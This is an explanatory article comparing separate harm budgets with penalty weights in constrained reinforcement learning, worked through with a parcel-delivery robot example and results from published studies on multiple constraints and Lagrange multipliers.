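# Setting limits on several harms at once: separate budgets compared with penalty weights

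## What a budget says and what a weight says

Many automated systems can cause more than one kind of harm. A robot on a pavement, for example, can collide with people or block their way. Designers have two standard ways to control these harms. They can give each kind of harm its own budget, which is a limit on how much of it the system may cause, or its own weight, which is the penalty subtracted from the system's score for each unit of that harm. Either way, somebody has to choose the numbers, which determine how much of each harm the system causes and how much useful work it gives up to avoid causing more.

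The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. In the 1990s, mathematicians were already studying how to maximise one score while keeping others within limits. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proposed making this formulation the standard way to state safety requirements for systems that learn.

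### Policy, reward and cost

A learning system meets a series of situations, called states, and picks an action in each. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, so a policy may choose at random, with odds fixed for each state. The reward is a number that rises as the system does more of its intended work. A cost is a measured amount of one kind of harm, and there is one cost for each kind the designers decide to count separately.

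Take a robot that carries parcels through a town. It can go straight down the shopping street at full speed (Fast), which gets parcels delivered promptly and gives pedestrians some frights. It can crawl down the same street (Slow), with few near misses but long spells in people's way. Or it can go round by the back streets (Detour), where it bothers few people and arrives late. These invented figures give the reward and the two costs of each route per 100 deliveries:

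| Route | Reward | Near misses | Blocked-pavement minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Slow | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Detour | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The robot must deliver. It cannot stay in the depot and score zero on both harms, so some harm is unavoidable. It may, however, mix the routes in any proportion. If F, S and D are the shares of parcels that go by Fast, Slow and Detour, with F + S + D = 1, then each 100 deliveries bring

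reward = 10F + 7S + 2D

near misses = 8F + 2S + 3D

blocked minutes = 2F + 8S + 3D

Half Fast and half Slow, for instance, gives a reward of 8.5 with 5 near misses and 5 blocked minutes. A policy here is a choice of F, S and D. Most real problems are more complicated, because each action changes the situation for the next one and the designers have to estimate the rates that the table provides here.

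### The two problems in symbols

The model that goes with budgets is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds costs and a budget for each. In the notation of Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is to

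maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K

Here π is the policy and J_R(π) is its average total reward over many runs. K is the number of costs, J_Ck(π) is the policy's average total of cost k, and d_k is the budget for that cost. A policy is feasible if it keeps within all K budgets, and the solution is the feasible policy with the most reward. For the robot, K = 2, d_1 is a number of near misses, and d_2 is a number of minutes. A person sets each d_k before training starts, because nothing in the model determines it. Ray and colleagues describe each as "a human-selected hyperparameter".

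The alternative is the weighted sum:

maximise J_R(π) − Σ w_k J_Ck(π)

The sign Σ means "add up over all K costs", and w_k is the weight on cost k, the amount of reward to subtract for each unit of that cost. A weight of 0.5 on near misses makes one near miss as bad as losing half a unit of reward. The problem now has no limits, only one number to make as large as possible. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls a function that combines several values into one a scalarisation. It links the practice to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the idea that maximising a single summed reward can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. Roy and colleagues answer that even if the hypothesis is true, it does not guarantee a reward function simple enough for a person to write down.

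Budgets can also make it worthwhile to act at random, which a single score never requires. In an example from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a system starts on the left two times in three and on the right otherwise, and only its first move counts. Starting on the right earns 1 point on a main score and 1 on a second score, whose average must not fall below zero. On the left, the system can stay and score 0 on both, or cross over and score +1 on the main score and −1 on the second. Always crossing gives a main average of 1 but a second average of −1/3, which breaks the limit. Never crossing gives 1/3 on both. Crossing half the time gives 0 on the second score and 2/3 on the main score, twice what the best fixed rule that meets the limit achieves. Only a little randomness is needed, since *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints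 some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. The blog post concedes that randomised decisions are hard to defend where people expect accountability. The robot can avoid this problem by following a fixed rota of routes, which gives the same rates per 100 deliveries as choosing routes at random.

A budget is hard to interpret without knowing its scale. Many formulations discount the future, so each step counts slightly less than the one before. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that the limit must then be on the same scale as the total it limits. For example, a system that causes 0.025 units of harm at every step accumulates 25 over 1,000 steps, but only 2.5 if each step counts one per cent less than the last. Someone who intended 25 as a plain total but entered it as a discounted one would allow ten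 times as much harm as intended.

What the limit applies to also matters. Wachi and colleagues distinguish limits on the average total, limits on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and limits that must hold at every step. The CMDP above limits averages, and an average of 5 near misses per 100 deliveries allows none in one batch of 100 and ten in the next. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) reports this kind of variation for a simulated car that had to reach goals without entering hazardous areas. Under a limit on the average, the car's mean cost was just below the budget, but single runs often went over, sometimes to more than twice the budget. Penalising only the cost above the budget reduced the expected excess almost to zero, with a fairly small loss of reward.

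### Fixing the amount or fixing the price

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot tasks, explains the difference between a weight and a budget with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a weight, the designer picks the fine at the start. If trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a budget, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

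A budget limits how much harm is allowed, but nobody knows beforehand how much reward the system will have to give up to stay within it. The solution does give each budget a multiplier, which is the implied exchange rate between reward and that harm. A weight sets this exchange rate in advance and puts no limit on the total harm, so the system will keep causing harm as long as each further unit brings in more reward than the weight takes away. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a penalty of 100 for a collision, which looks prohibitive but does not deter a system that expects to gain more than 100 by colliding.

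This makes a weight hard to judge by looking at it. Ray and colleagues observe that no formula can convert a desired level of safety into the correct penalty before training, or predict the level of safety from a given penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add that a weight has no meaning by itself, since it only relates a harm to a reward and to other harms that may all have different units, whereas a limit is in the units of the harm. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights produced averages no higher than 54 per cent, and the six largest overshot to 75 or more. A finer search might well have found a weight that worked, as they acknowledge, but they could not have worked out from the numbers where to look.

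Another complaint about weights is that they make operators less accountable, which may matter more to anyone who has to judge numbers that somebody else chose. If an operator raises the robot's budget from 4 near misses to 6, anyone can see that the requirement is looser. Lowering a weight from 0.9 to 0.7 may have the same effect on the street, but it looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated level to check the result against.

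Weights have an advantage below the limit. A budget of 5 near misses gives the robot no reason to prefer 1 to 5, and if allowing near misses makes it faster, it will use up the allowance. A weight makes every near miss count, including the first. Ray and colleagues defend budgets against this objection by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer. That is plausible for the load on a bridge but much less so for near misses, because each one frightened somebody. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants.

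Budgets do not always remove the need for trial runs either. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers had to train a system without limits to learn the normal range of costs before they could pick sensible thresholds. Budgets and weights also depend on the same measurements, so if the robot's sensors miss half the frightened pedestrians, both will be wrong.

### One harm and several

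With a single harm, the choice between the two methods matters less because there is only one number to adjust. Raising the weight on a single harm never makes the best policy cause more of it, so a designer can try a weight, measure the resulting harm, and raise or lower the weight accordingly. Ramirez and colleagues describe such a search for a network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. It took seven training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it. The designer can also easily check whether a single budget can be met, by finding the policy that causes the least harm, ignoring reward, and seeing whether it stays within the budget.

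Both procedures can fail when there is a second harm. Suppose the town raises the weight on near misses until the robot switches from Fast to Slow. Near misses fall from 8 to 2, but blocked minutes rise from 2 to 8. The town then has to reconsider the weight on blocked minutes, and changing it may increase near misses again. Checking each budget separately can also fail, because the robot may be able to meet either budget alone but not both together. Slow has the fewest near misses and Fast the fewest blocked minutes, and the robot cannot send every parcel by both.

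Roy and colleagues measured how quickly the search for weights becomes unmanageable as requirements are added. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time. They could also require it to stay off forbidden terrain and to avoid running out of energy, each 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, in every combination.

| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
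|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | All met the requirement, many with good performance |
| 2 | 49 | 2 met both and performed well |
| 3 | 343 | None met all three and performed well |

The collapse is partly due to the coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would help somewhat. But trying every combination of seven values for each of K weights still takes 7^K runs. How hard the weights are to find depends on which harms are involved as well as how many. The marker requirement hardly interfered with the main task, while the forbidden terrain was in the way of it.

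Trained systems also have trouble with several budgets. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that receive the remaining budget as an input, so that an operator can change it without retraining. Researchers had designed these systems for one budget. When Ni and colleagues changed several budgets at once, to combinations unlike those in the training data, a standard system badly exceeded its limits.

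Much of the research avoids the problem by setting only one limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires present their method for a single constraint and call the extension to several straightforward. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one constraint in their own experiments, counting an unsafe interaction as 1 whatever its source. Combining harms hides how much of each there is. If the town adds the delivery robot's near misses to its blocked minutes, Fast and Slow both score 10, although Fast causes four times as many near misses and Slow blocks the pavement for four times as long.

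## Dividing harm into types and counting the numbers to be set

A single total for near misses and blocked minutes does not distinguish Fast from Slow, so the town needs to count at least two types of harm separately. It could count many more, for example by separating near misses with cyclists from near misses with pedestrians, or by adding noise at night. Each added type requires at least one more number to be set, and how designers draw up the list of types can change what the robot does even when they don't intend it to.

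### Choosing the harms and their units

Leaving a harm off the list is risky because limits on other harms can make it worse. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, trained a six-wheeled robot with telescopic legs to stand up, and compared versions trained with shorter and longer lists of limits. The shortest list required the right final pose and no falls. The longer lists added limits on the body touching the floor, on hip joints turning faster than 2 radians per second, and on the final tilt of the body.

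| Limits in training | Body touching floor (%) | Fastest leg swing (radians per second) | Final sideways tilt (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falls | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Same, plus floor contact | 0.1 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Same, plus leg swing | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Same, plus tilt | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.06 |

Limiting floor contact alone almost tripled the speed of the legs, to more than four times what the researchers considered safe. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so the small differences in floor contact may be due to chance, but the changes in leg speed and tilt are large. Even with the full list of limits, the robot did not quite meet the requirement of zero floor contact.

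Designers also choose where to draw the line between the task and the harms. Ishihara and colleagues set the reward to zero and described the whole task through limits, including one for each of the robot's six hip angles and six knee positions at the end of the run. None of the five ordinary reward functions they wrote by hand got the robot fully upright, but a version with only the pose and fall limits did. Five attempts cannot show that no reward function would work, and they do not claim this. They expect their approach to struggle when a task has no natural target, such as walking as fast as possible.

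Each harm then needs a unit with a denominator. The delivery robot's harms are measured per 100 deliveries, and Fast has four times as many near misses as Slow on that measure. If Slow takes twice as long per parcel, Fast has eight times as many per hour on the street. Both figures are correct, but a budget per hour would allow Slow twice as many near misses per parcel as Fast. Residents may care most about near misses per day, which also depend on how many parcels the town orders.

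### Costs that count events

Roy and colleagues recommend a particularly simple kind of cost, the indicator cost. It equals 1 at each step where a given event occurs and 0 at every other step:

C_k(s, a) = 1 if event k occurs when the system takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise

The average of an indicator cost over many steps is the share of steps on which the event occurs, so the budget is a rate between 0 and 1, whatever the event. Discounting makes ordinary budgets hard to interpret, but with indicator costs, dividing the discounted budget by the total weight of the steps gives the rate. For example, if each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, a long run has a total weight of 100 steps, so a discounted budget of 1 means a rate of 1 per cent.

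Ubisoft, the video game company where some of this work took place, gives the example of a game character that jumps too much. It is easier to say that the character may jump 10 per cent of the time, which leaves room for the jumps it needs, than to decide how many points to deduct for each jump. Reversing a requirement is also easy, because the cost of not doing something is 1 minus the cost of doing it.

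A rate is easy to understand, but people still have to choose it. Roy and colleagues allowed the character to stand on lava, their forbidden terrain, for 1 per cent of the time in a small test world and 0.1 per cent in a larger one. Somebody also has to define the event. If the robot's designers count any approach within half a metre as a near miss, they have chosen another number, and a threshold of one metre would give a different rate on the same streets.

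Indicator costs discard information about severity. Brushing past somebody at walking pace counts the same as missing a child by a centimetre at full speed. Designers can add a second indicator for severe cases, but they then have to set another budget.

Dividing by the number of steps causes subtler problems. If a system spends 5 of 200 steps in a forbidden area, its rate is 2.5 per cent. Another 300 steps in safe areas would lower the rate to 1 per cent, with no fewer violations. A limit on the rate per step can also be less strict than it sounds. If a violation occurs independently with 1 per cent probability at each step, about 63 per cent of 100-step trips include at least one. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by counting whole trips. A trip scores 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The drawback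 is that once a trip has broken the rule, further violations do not change its score.

### Learning the range from a system without limits

When a harm is a quantity rather than an event, designers can train a system without limits, measure how much harm it causes, and set budgets below that level. This works reasonably well for one harm. With several, the measurements can be misleading, because nothing in the system's training rewarded trading one harm for another.

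Without limits, the delivery robot sends every parcel by Fast, with 8 near misses and 2 blocked minutes. Suppose the town sets a blocked-minute budget of 3, which is 50% more than the robot uses. This budget alone doesn't reduce the reward, because Fast already meets it. With only a near-miss budget of 5, the robot could split its parcels equally between Fast and Slow for a reward of 8.5. With both budgets, the best it can do is send 5/12 of the parcels by Fast, 1/12 by Slow and half by Detour, for a reward of 5.75. So once the near-miss budget is in place, adding the blocked-minute budget lowers the reward by 2.75.

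Even for a single harm, the range does not show where a limit starts to reduce reward. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on eight standard tasks, with 25 fixed weights for each, to map how much reward is achievable at each level of harm. They also picked the most suitable weight for particular budgets. Raising the budget from 10 to 25 barely changed the reward in a task where the robot moves in a circle, from 43 to 45, but raised it from 6 to 24 in a task where the robot has to reach goals. A designer who reused one task's budget for the other would have no warning of this difference. The whole study took 2,480 training runs.

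### Listing a harm twice and splitting it in two

Long lists of harms tend to contain overlaps. One department may ask the designers to count near misses, and another may ask them to count emergency stops for people in the way. If these are the same events under two names, the effect of listing both depends on whether the designers use weights or budgets.

Take weights first, with 0.6 for each near miss and 0.2 for each blocked minute. The weighted sums are:

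- Fast: 10 − 0.6 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.8
- Slow: 7 − 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.2
- Detour: 2 − 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.4

The robot takes Fast. Adding emergency stops to the list with their own weight of 0.6 would double the penalty for each near miss to 1.2. Fast would then score 0, Slow 3 and Detour −2.2, so the robot would switch to Slow and block the pavement for 8 minutes instead of 2, even though nobody had decided that near misses were twice as bad as before.

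A duplicated budget has no such effect. A robot that causes at most 5 near misses also makes at most 5 emergency stops, so adding the second budget changes neither which policies are feasible nor which is best. If the budgets differ, only the lower one matters. Ishihara and colleagues could therefore set 12 separate pose limits without deciding how much pose should matter relative to falling. A weighted sum with equal weights would have had 12 terms for pose and only one for falls.

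This protection applies to the solution, but a duplicate budget may still change how training goes. The usual training method keeps a multiplier for each budget and raises it while the system is over the limit. Two copies of a budget have two multipliers, which rise together, so the combined penalty grows twice as fast. Roy and colleagues scale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the reward always add up to 1. If all of these start equal, the reward gets a third of the total with two budgets, and a quarter when one budget is duplicated. Duplicates can also matter when no policy meets all the budgets. Some budgets must then be violated, and a harm with two multipliers has more influence on the resulting violations than a harm with one.

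If the designers split near misses into two costs, one for pedestrians and one for cyclists, and give both the old weight, the weighted sum does not change. Halving each weight because there are now two costs would halve the penalty by mistake.

Splitting a budget usually makes it stricter. Suppose Fast's 8 near misses involve 7 pedestrians and 1 cyclist, Slow's involve 1 of each, and Detour's involve 1 pedestrian and 2 cyclists. With one budget of 5 for all near misses, and no limit on blocked minutes, the best policy is half Fast and half Slow. It earns 8.5 and causes near misses with 4 pedestrians and 1 cyclist. If the budget is split equally, with 2.5 for each group, the robot can send only a quarter of its parcels by Fast before it reaches the pedestrian limit. The reward falls to 7.75 and total near misses fall to 3.5, because the robot cannot transfer the 1.5 units left in the cyclists'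 budget to pedestrians.

Splitting the budget into 4 and 1 would not have reduced the reward, but only someone who already knew the best policy could have picked those figures. A town may still prefer the equal split, because a total of 5 would also permit 5 near misses with cyclists and none with pedestrians. If cyclists deserve protection of their own, the town has to accept the lower reward. An operator who replaces two limits of 2.5 with a total of 5 has relaxed the requirement, even though the sum is unchanged, because the total allows uneven splits that the separate limits ruled out.

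### Counting the numbers

The two methods appear to need the same number of settings, since K harms require either K budgets or K weights. Some designers also put a weight on the reward, which makes K + 1 weights, but one is redundant because only their ratios matter. Both methods also need definitions of the costs. Ubisoft lists these definitions as a remaining burden of budgets, but a weight on near misses also requires a definition of a near miss.

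The differences in how many numbers must be set come from additions to the basic version. A budget may need a relaxation penalty, which applies to each unit by which the system exceeds the limit. If the system cannot meet every budget, these penalties determine which ones it exceeds and by how much. With one penalty for each of K budgets, the designers must set K limits and K weights.

Weights may need interaction terms. A plain weighted sum treats the damage from one harm as independent of the others. But a near miss may be worse when the robot is blocking the pavement and people have to step into the road. The penalty for two harms might then be

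w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₁₂C₁C₂

with an extra weight w₁₂ for moments when both harms occur. K harms form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible terms grows roughly with the square of K. Budgets do not escape this, since a designer who wants to limit near misses on a blocked pavement also has to add a cost for the combination. In practice, few pairs are likely to deserve a term, and the count for all pairs is the worst case.

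If the numbers differ between groups of people, places or times of day, both methods need a full set for each group, which multiplies the total by the number of groups, G. The table shows how quickly the total grows.

| Numbers to choose | 2 harms | 5 harms | 10 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One budget or one weight per harm | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Budgets with relaxation prices | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Weights with a term for every pair | 3 | 15 | 55 |
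| One budget or weight per harm in each of 4 districts | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Weights with all pairs in each of 4 districts | 12 | 60 | 220 |

A budget can also be split by district. If the robot meets a limit of 5 near misses per 100 deliveries in every district, it meets the same limit for the whole town, but it can meet the limit for the town while exceeding it in one district. At the extreme, a limit can apply separately in every state the system might reach. Nobody could set that many multipliers by hand, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to produce them.

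### The settings behind a budget

The usual training method for budgets adds numbers that seldom appear in a statement of requirements. After each round of training it changes every multiplier λ_k by the rule

new λ_k = λ_k + η (J_Ck(π) − d_k), or zero if the result is negative

where η is the step size.

Suppose the delivery robot has a near-miss budget of 5 and no other limit, and starts with a multiplier of zero. It takes Fast, which exceeds the budget by 3 near misses. It will prefer Slow once the multiplier passes 0.5, where 10 − 8λ equals 7 − 2λ. With a step size of 0.05, each round adds 0.15 to the multiplier, and the robot changes route after 4 rounds. With a step size of 0.005, it changes after 34 rounds. If each round consists of 100 deliveries on real streets, the robot causes 12 near misses beyond its budget with the larger step size and 102 with the smaller one. *Lagrangian Methods*,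 part of the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, warns that the system may earn little reward if the multiplier's starting value or the step size is too large, and may break its limits if they are too small.

The effect of a given step size also depends on the units. If the designers measure blocked pavement in seconds instead of minutes, the excess over the budget becomes 60 times larger and the required multiplier 60 times smaller, so under the simple rule above, the same step size acts 3,600 times as strongly. Indicator costs reduce this problem because they all run from 0 to 1.

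The choice of rule can matter as much as the step size. Spoor and colleagues compared the simple rule with PID control, a method from engineering. PID control also reacts to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising, and it has three step sizes instead of one. In the goal-reaching task, the simple rule ended with an average cost of 9 and a reward of 7, while PID control ended with a cost of 27 and a reward of 22, even though both specifications would have stated the same budget of 10. Neither rule was best across all tasks and limits.

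Some researchers test penalty weights to make their budgets work. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a maximum for the multiplier in each of five simulated environments. To set each maximum, the researchers tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest one up to which the system kept more than 75 per cent of the reward it earned with no penalty. The maximum was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two. The researchers also used these values as the step sizes.

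Roy and colleagues list different multiplier settings for the small world and the large one, although Ubisoft reports that their method moved from the first to the second with no change to these settings. The step size is 0.03 in the small world and 0.00005 in the large one. Someone did choose new values, but the gap is smaller than it looks because the multipliers change every 2,000 steps in the small world and at every step in the large one.

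These settings often apply to all the budgets together, which makes them easier to manage. Ten budgets may need ten multipliers but only one step size. The settings are also easier to check than weights, because a poor step size causes a measured harm to miss its stated limit.

### The grid search in detail

The best-known evidence that weights become unmanageable is the search by Roy and colleagues, in which 2 of 49 training runs succeeded with two requirements and none of 343 with three. Their simulated character earned a reward for reaching its goal and small amounts for getting closer. The penalties were all indicator costs:

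new reward = R − w₁ × (not looking at the marker) − w₂ × (on lava) − w₃ × (out of energy)

The seven values for each weight ranged from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Every run lasted 3 million steps, and the researchers then tested the trained character over 1,000 attempts.

With only the marker requirement, weights between 0.1 and 2 generally left the character good at reaching its goal. With the lava requirement added, only two pairs of weights succeeded, 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. The weights differ by a factor of 20 in the first pair and 4 in the second, so finding one pair gives little guidance about the other. The searches with one, two and three requirements used about 1.2 billion steps in total.

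This shows that a designer who tries weights blindly will waste a lot of computation. It is weaker evidence that budgets are easier to choose than weights.

A grid is a poor way to search for weights. Seven values across a hundredfold range leave gaps of a little more than a factor of two on average, and good combinations can fall between them. A grid search also doesn't use the results of earlier runs. If the character stood on lava too often in one run, a designer would raise the weight on lava for the next. The training method for budgets makes this kind of adjustment many times within one run. The experiment therefore partly compares an uninformed search for weights with an informed one.

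The fixed weights may also have done worse because their training was too short. Roy and colleagues trained each grid run, which had three requirements, for 3 million steps, but trained their budget-based runs with five requirements for 10 million. Some of the 343 combinations might have succeeded with more training. A fixed weight also applies in full from the first step, before the character has learned to reach the goal, whereas a multiplier can start low.

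The most important objection is that budgets may have to be searched for too. Roy and colleagues started with three required rates, 90 per cent for the marker and 99 per cent for the other two, and searched only for weights that would meet them. A town that does not know which limits its robot can meet has to try different budgets as well, and seven values for each of three budgets also make 343 combinations. Even with the requirements given, the plain budget method met five limits but failed the main task until the researchers added a further limit on failure to reach the goal.

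Budgets still have an advantage here. If the people in charge already know the rates they want, the training method can search for the weights automatically. If they do not, budgets save less work, though a failed run at least shows which limit the system exceeded and by how much.

### Newer methods for many limits

Girgis and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the grid-search study, compared budgets with weights on a simulated driving benchmark. They took a model that had learned from recorded driving and trained it further to make progress along its route while following three rules: avoid collisions that would be its fault, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct direction. The budget version had a target of 99 per cent for each rule. The weighted versions used either equal weights of 0.25 for the three rules and the driving score, or "informed" weights that put 0.8 on the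 drivable area, where the starting model was weakest. The table gives the results on real driving scenes.

| Version | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Correct direction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 |
| Equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.954 |
| Informed weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.890 |
| Budgets | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 |

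Both sets of weights led to faster progress but left the model worse on all three rules than it was at the start. The budget version improved on all three but made less progress, and it fell slightly short of every target. The comparison included only two sets of weights, so it cannot show that weights would have failed after a proper search.

Girgis and colleagues also found that changing one weight can alter the influence of the others. Their training method scores a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the designers first combine the reward and penalties into one score, every weight affects that spread. For example, if a reward and two costs vary equally and independently, and all have a weight of 1, each has an influence of 1/√3, or 0.58, on the result. Tripling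 one weight raises its influence only to 0.90 and cuts that of the other two to 0.30, even though their weights are still 1.

Rescaling the reward and each cost separately before adding them removes this effect. In a grid world with lava, rescaling the combined sum almost eliminated contact with lava at a weight of 0.01, the smallest positive weight the researchers tried. With separate rescaling, contact fell gradually as the weight rose. Separate rescaling would make it much easier for designers to search for several weights by hand, because each weight has roughly the effect its size suggests.

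Other methods adjust the weights automatically, so designers do not have to find them first. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) shifts the balance from reward towards penalty as a walking robot approaches its limits, and shifts it back when the robot is well within them. A 60-kilogram four-legged robot almost never broke its limits during training, and a physical robot learned to walk from scratch in under an hour without falling. Such methods blur the distinction between budgets and weights, because designers set the thresholds and the system works out the weights.

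### How much more data several limits need

Extra limits also make learning itself more demanding. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, calculated how many samples are enough to find a policy whose reward is within a small error ε of the best. A sample here is one observation of what follows from an action in a state. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number for each combination of state and action grows as

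K / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) if the system may exceed each budget by up to ε

K³ / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) if it may not exceed any budget at all

Here γ is the discount factor, such as 0.99 when each step counts 1 per cent less than the last, and ζ is the safety margin, the largest amount by which some policy can stay below all the budgets at once. Going from two harms to four doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by eight.

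These sample counts are sufficient, but a better method may need fewer. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the cube is unnecessary, because an earlier method for strict budgets has a bound that grows only in proportion to K, though it depends more heavily on γ. Another earlier method, for budgets that allow small violations, has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of K. Such bounds can be loose, since duplicating a budget raises K without making the problem harder.

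*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also finds that strict budgets need more samples. When small violations are permitted, the number of samples needed grows at the same rate as in learning with no constraints. The bound for strict budgets again contains 1/ζ².

The size of the margin can matter more than the number of harms. Suppose the delivery robot's budgets are 5 near misses and 5 blocked minutes. The Detour route causes 3 of each, and no mixture of routes brings both below 3, so the margin is 2. Lowering both budgets to 4 halves the margin and quadruples the strict bound. Lowering them to 3.5 makes the bound 16 times as large as it was at 5, even though there are still only two harms.

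## Converting budgets into weights and back

Suppose the town sets the delivery robot's budgets at 4 near misses and 4 blocked minutes per 100 deliveries. Fast exceeds the near-miss budget, Slow exceeds the blocked-minute budget, and Detour meets both but earns a reward of only 2. A mixture of routes can meet both budgets and earn much more, and the calculation that finds it also gives a weight for each harm. These weights are enough to work out the most reward the robot can earn within its budgets, but not which mixture it should use.

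### From budgets to weights

The standard method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, moves the limits into the quantity to be maximised. The Lagrangian of a constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_Ck(π) − d_k)

where λ_k is the multiplier for budget k and is never negative. A policy loses λ_k for each unit of cost above the budget and gains λ_k for each unit below it. Once the multipliers are fixed, the terms λ_k d_k are the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian means maximising a weighted sum with the multipliers as weights.

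If the robot uses up both budgets, its shares of the three routes must satisfy

8F + 2S + 3D = 4

2F + 8S + 3D = 4

F + S + D = 1

The solution is 1/4 Fast, 1/4 Slow and 1/2 Detour, with a reward of 5.25. The multipliers come from comparing the routes. If one route had a higher weighted sum than the others, the robot could raise the Lagrangian by sending more parcels that way, so all three must score the same:

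10 − 8λ₁ − 2λ₂ = 7 − 2λ₁ − 8λ₂ = 2 − 3λ₁ − 3λ₂

This gives λ₁ = 1.875 for near misses and λ₂ = 1.375 for blocked minutes. Each route then scores −7.75, so every mixture does too. It follows that no other mixture that meets both budgets is better, because the penalties of such a mixture total at most 4 × 1.875 + 4 × 1.375 = 13, and its reward is therefore at most 13 − 7.75 = 5.25.

### Reading a multiplier as a price

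A budget's multiplier is the rate at which the best reward rises as that budget increases. If the town raises the near-miss budget from 4 to 5, the best reward rises from 5.25 to 7.125, a gain of 1.875. If it raises the blocked-minute budget to 5 instead, the best reward rises by 1.375.

A budget that does not limit the robot has a multiplier of zero. With budgets of 5 near misses and 6 blocked minutes, the best policy is half Fast and half Slow, which causes 5 of each. One blocked minute is left over, so a larger allowance would earn nothing more and its multiplier is zero. The near-miss multiplier is 0.5, because one more near miss lets the robot move a sixth of its parcels from Slow to Fast, and Fast earns 3 more than Slow. At the solution, either the system uses the whole of a budget or that budget's multiplier is zero, a rule called complementary slackness.

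Multipliers can change abruptly as budgets change. With both budgets at 5, half Fast and half Slow is again the best mixture. Loosening the near-miss budget by one unit adds 0.5 to the reward, but tightening it by one unit subtracts 1.875, because the robot then has to send some parcels by Detour. Any near-miss multiplier between 0.5 and 1.875 is valid, as long as the blocked-minute multiplier is 0.5 lower. An operator who reported only the lowest valid near-miss multiplier would make the loss from tightening the budget look almost four times smaller than it is.

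A multiplier also doesn't measure how bad a harm is. If Detour earned 5 instead of 2, the multipliers with both budgets at 4 would fall to 1.125 and 0.625, even though near misses would frighten people just as much.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that, for a single budget, the multiplier is at most the reward lost by switching to a safer policy, divided by that policy's margin below the budget. The same reasoning works for two budgets. Detour stays 1 below each of the robot's budgets and earns 3.25 less than the best mixture, so the two multipliers can add up to at most 3.25, which is their actual total. If no policy stays strictly below every budget, the multipliers may grow without limit.

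### Finding the multipliers by trial

Designers of real systems can seldom solve these equations, because they do not have a table of every policy's costs. They can still try some weights, find the best policy for them, and calculate its Lagrangian. This value is an upper bound on the reward of any policy that meets the budgets. Such a policy has no excess costs, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward, and no policy has a larger Lagrangian than the best one. The table gives each route's weighted sum and the upper bound for four pairs of weights.

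| Near-miss weight | Blocked-minute weight | Fast | Slow | Detour | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.4 | −6.4 | −7.6 | −7.3 | 6.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | −8.4 | −6.6 | −7.6 | 6.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | −9.0 | −9.0 | −8.5 | 5.5 |
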